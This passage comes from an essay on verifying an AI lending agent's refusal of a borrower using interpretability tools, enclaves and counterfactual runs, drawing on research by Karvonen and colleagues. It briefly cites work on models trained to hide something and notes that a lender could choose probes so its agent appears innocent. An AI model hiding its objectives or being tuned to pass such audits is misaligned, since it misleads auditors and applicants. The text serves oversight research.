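The value measures how closely the model's state at that step points in the direction *v*, whether or not the text mentions safety. A lender could build a direction for "insecure employment" from pairs of applications that differ only in the type of contract. But if the lender chooses the pairs and the layer of the model to measure, it could look for a direction on which its agent appears innocent. The enclave would sign the result whether those choices were good or bad, as it would with a SHAP reference group.

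Current tools also do poorly at explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model the record of a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools that translate activations into words or lists of features, but none improved its predictions. The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier research on models deliberately trained to hide something, where the hidden subject stood out because it was not in the prompt. D's contract and his debt ratio are both in his file, so a tool would probably detect both.

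The tools almost never connected the feature to the behaviour. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused it in only 0.6% of cases. If a signed output read "employment contract, debt, refusal", D's verifier would have to guess whether the contract or the debt led to the refusal.

Asking the model why it decided has the same problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved. But in a further test, a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. If D's verifier asks the agent whether 39% would have been enough, the agent's answer is a prediction, which the verifier can check with 20 runs.

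Tools that change activations instead of only reading them may be more promising. An enclave could suppress the direction for "insecure employment" and see whether the agent then approves D. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such interventions from their comparison because they come close to running the experiment itself, which is what the verifier wants. The enclave would need the model's weights, and the auditor would have to show beforehand that suppressing the direction removes that concept and little else. One reasonable test would be to measure the tool's error rate on a set of cases with known causes, like those Karvonen and colleagues collected. Until a tool passes such a test, its output can at most suggest which field to remove from D's file next.
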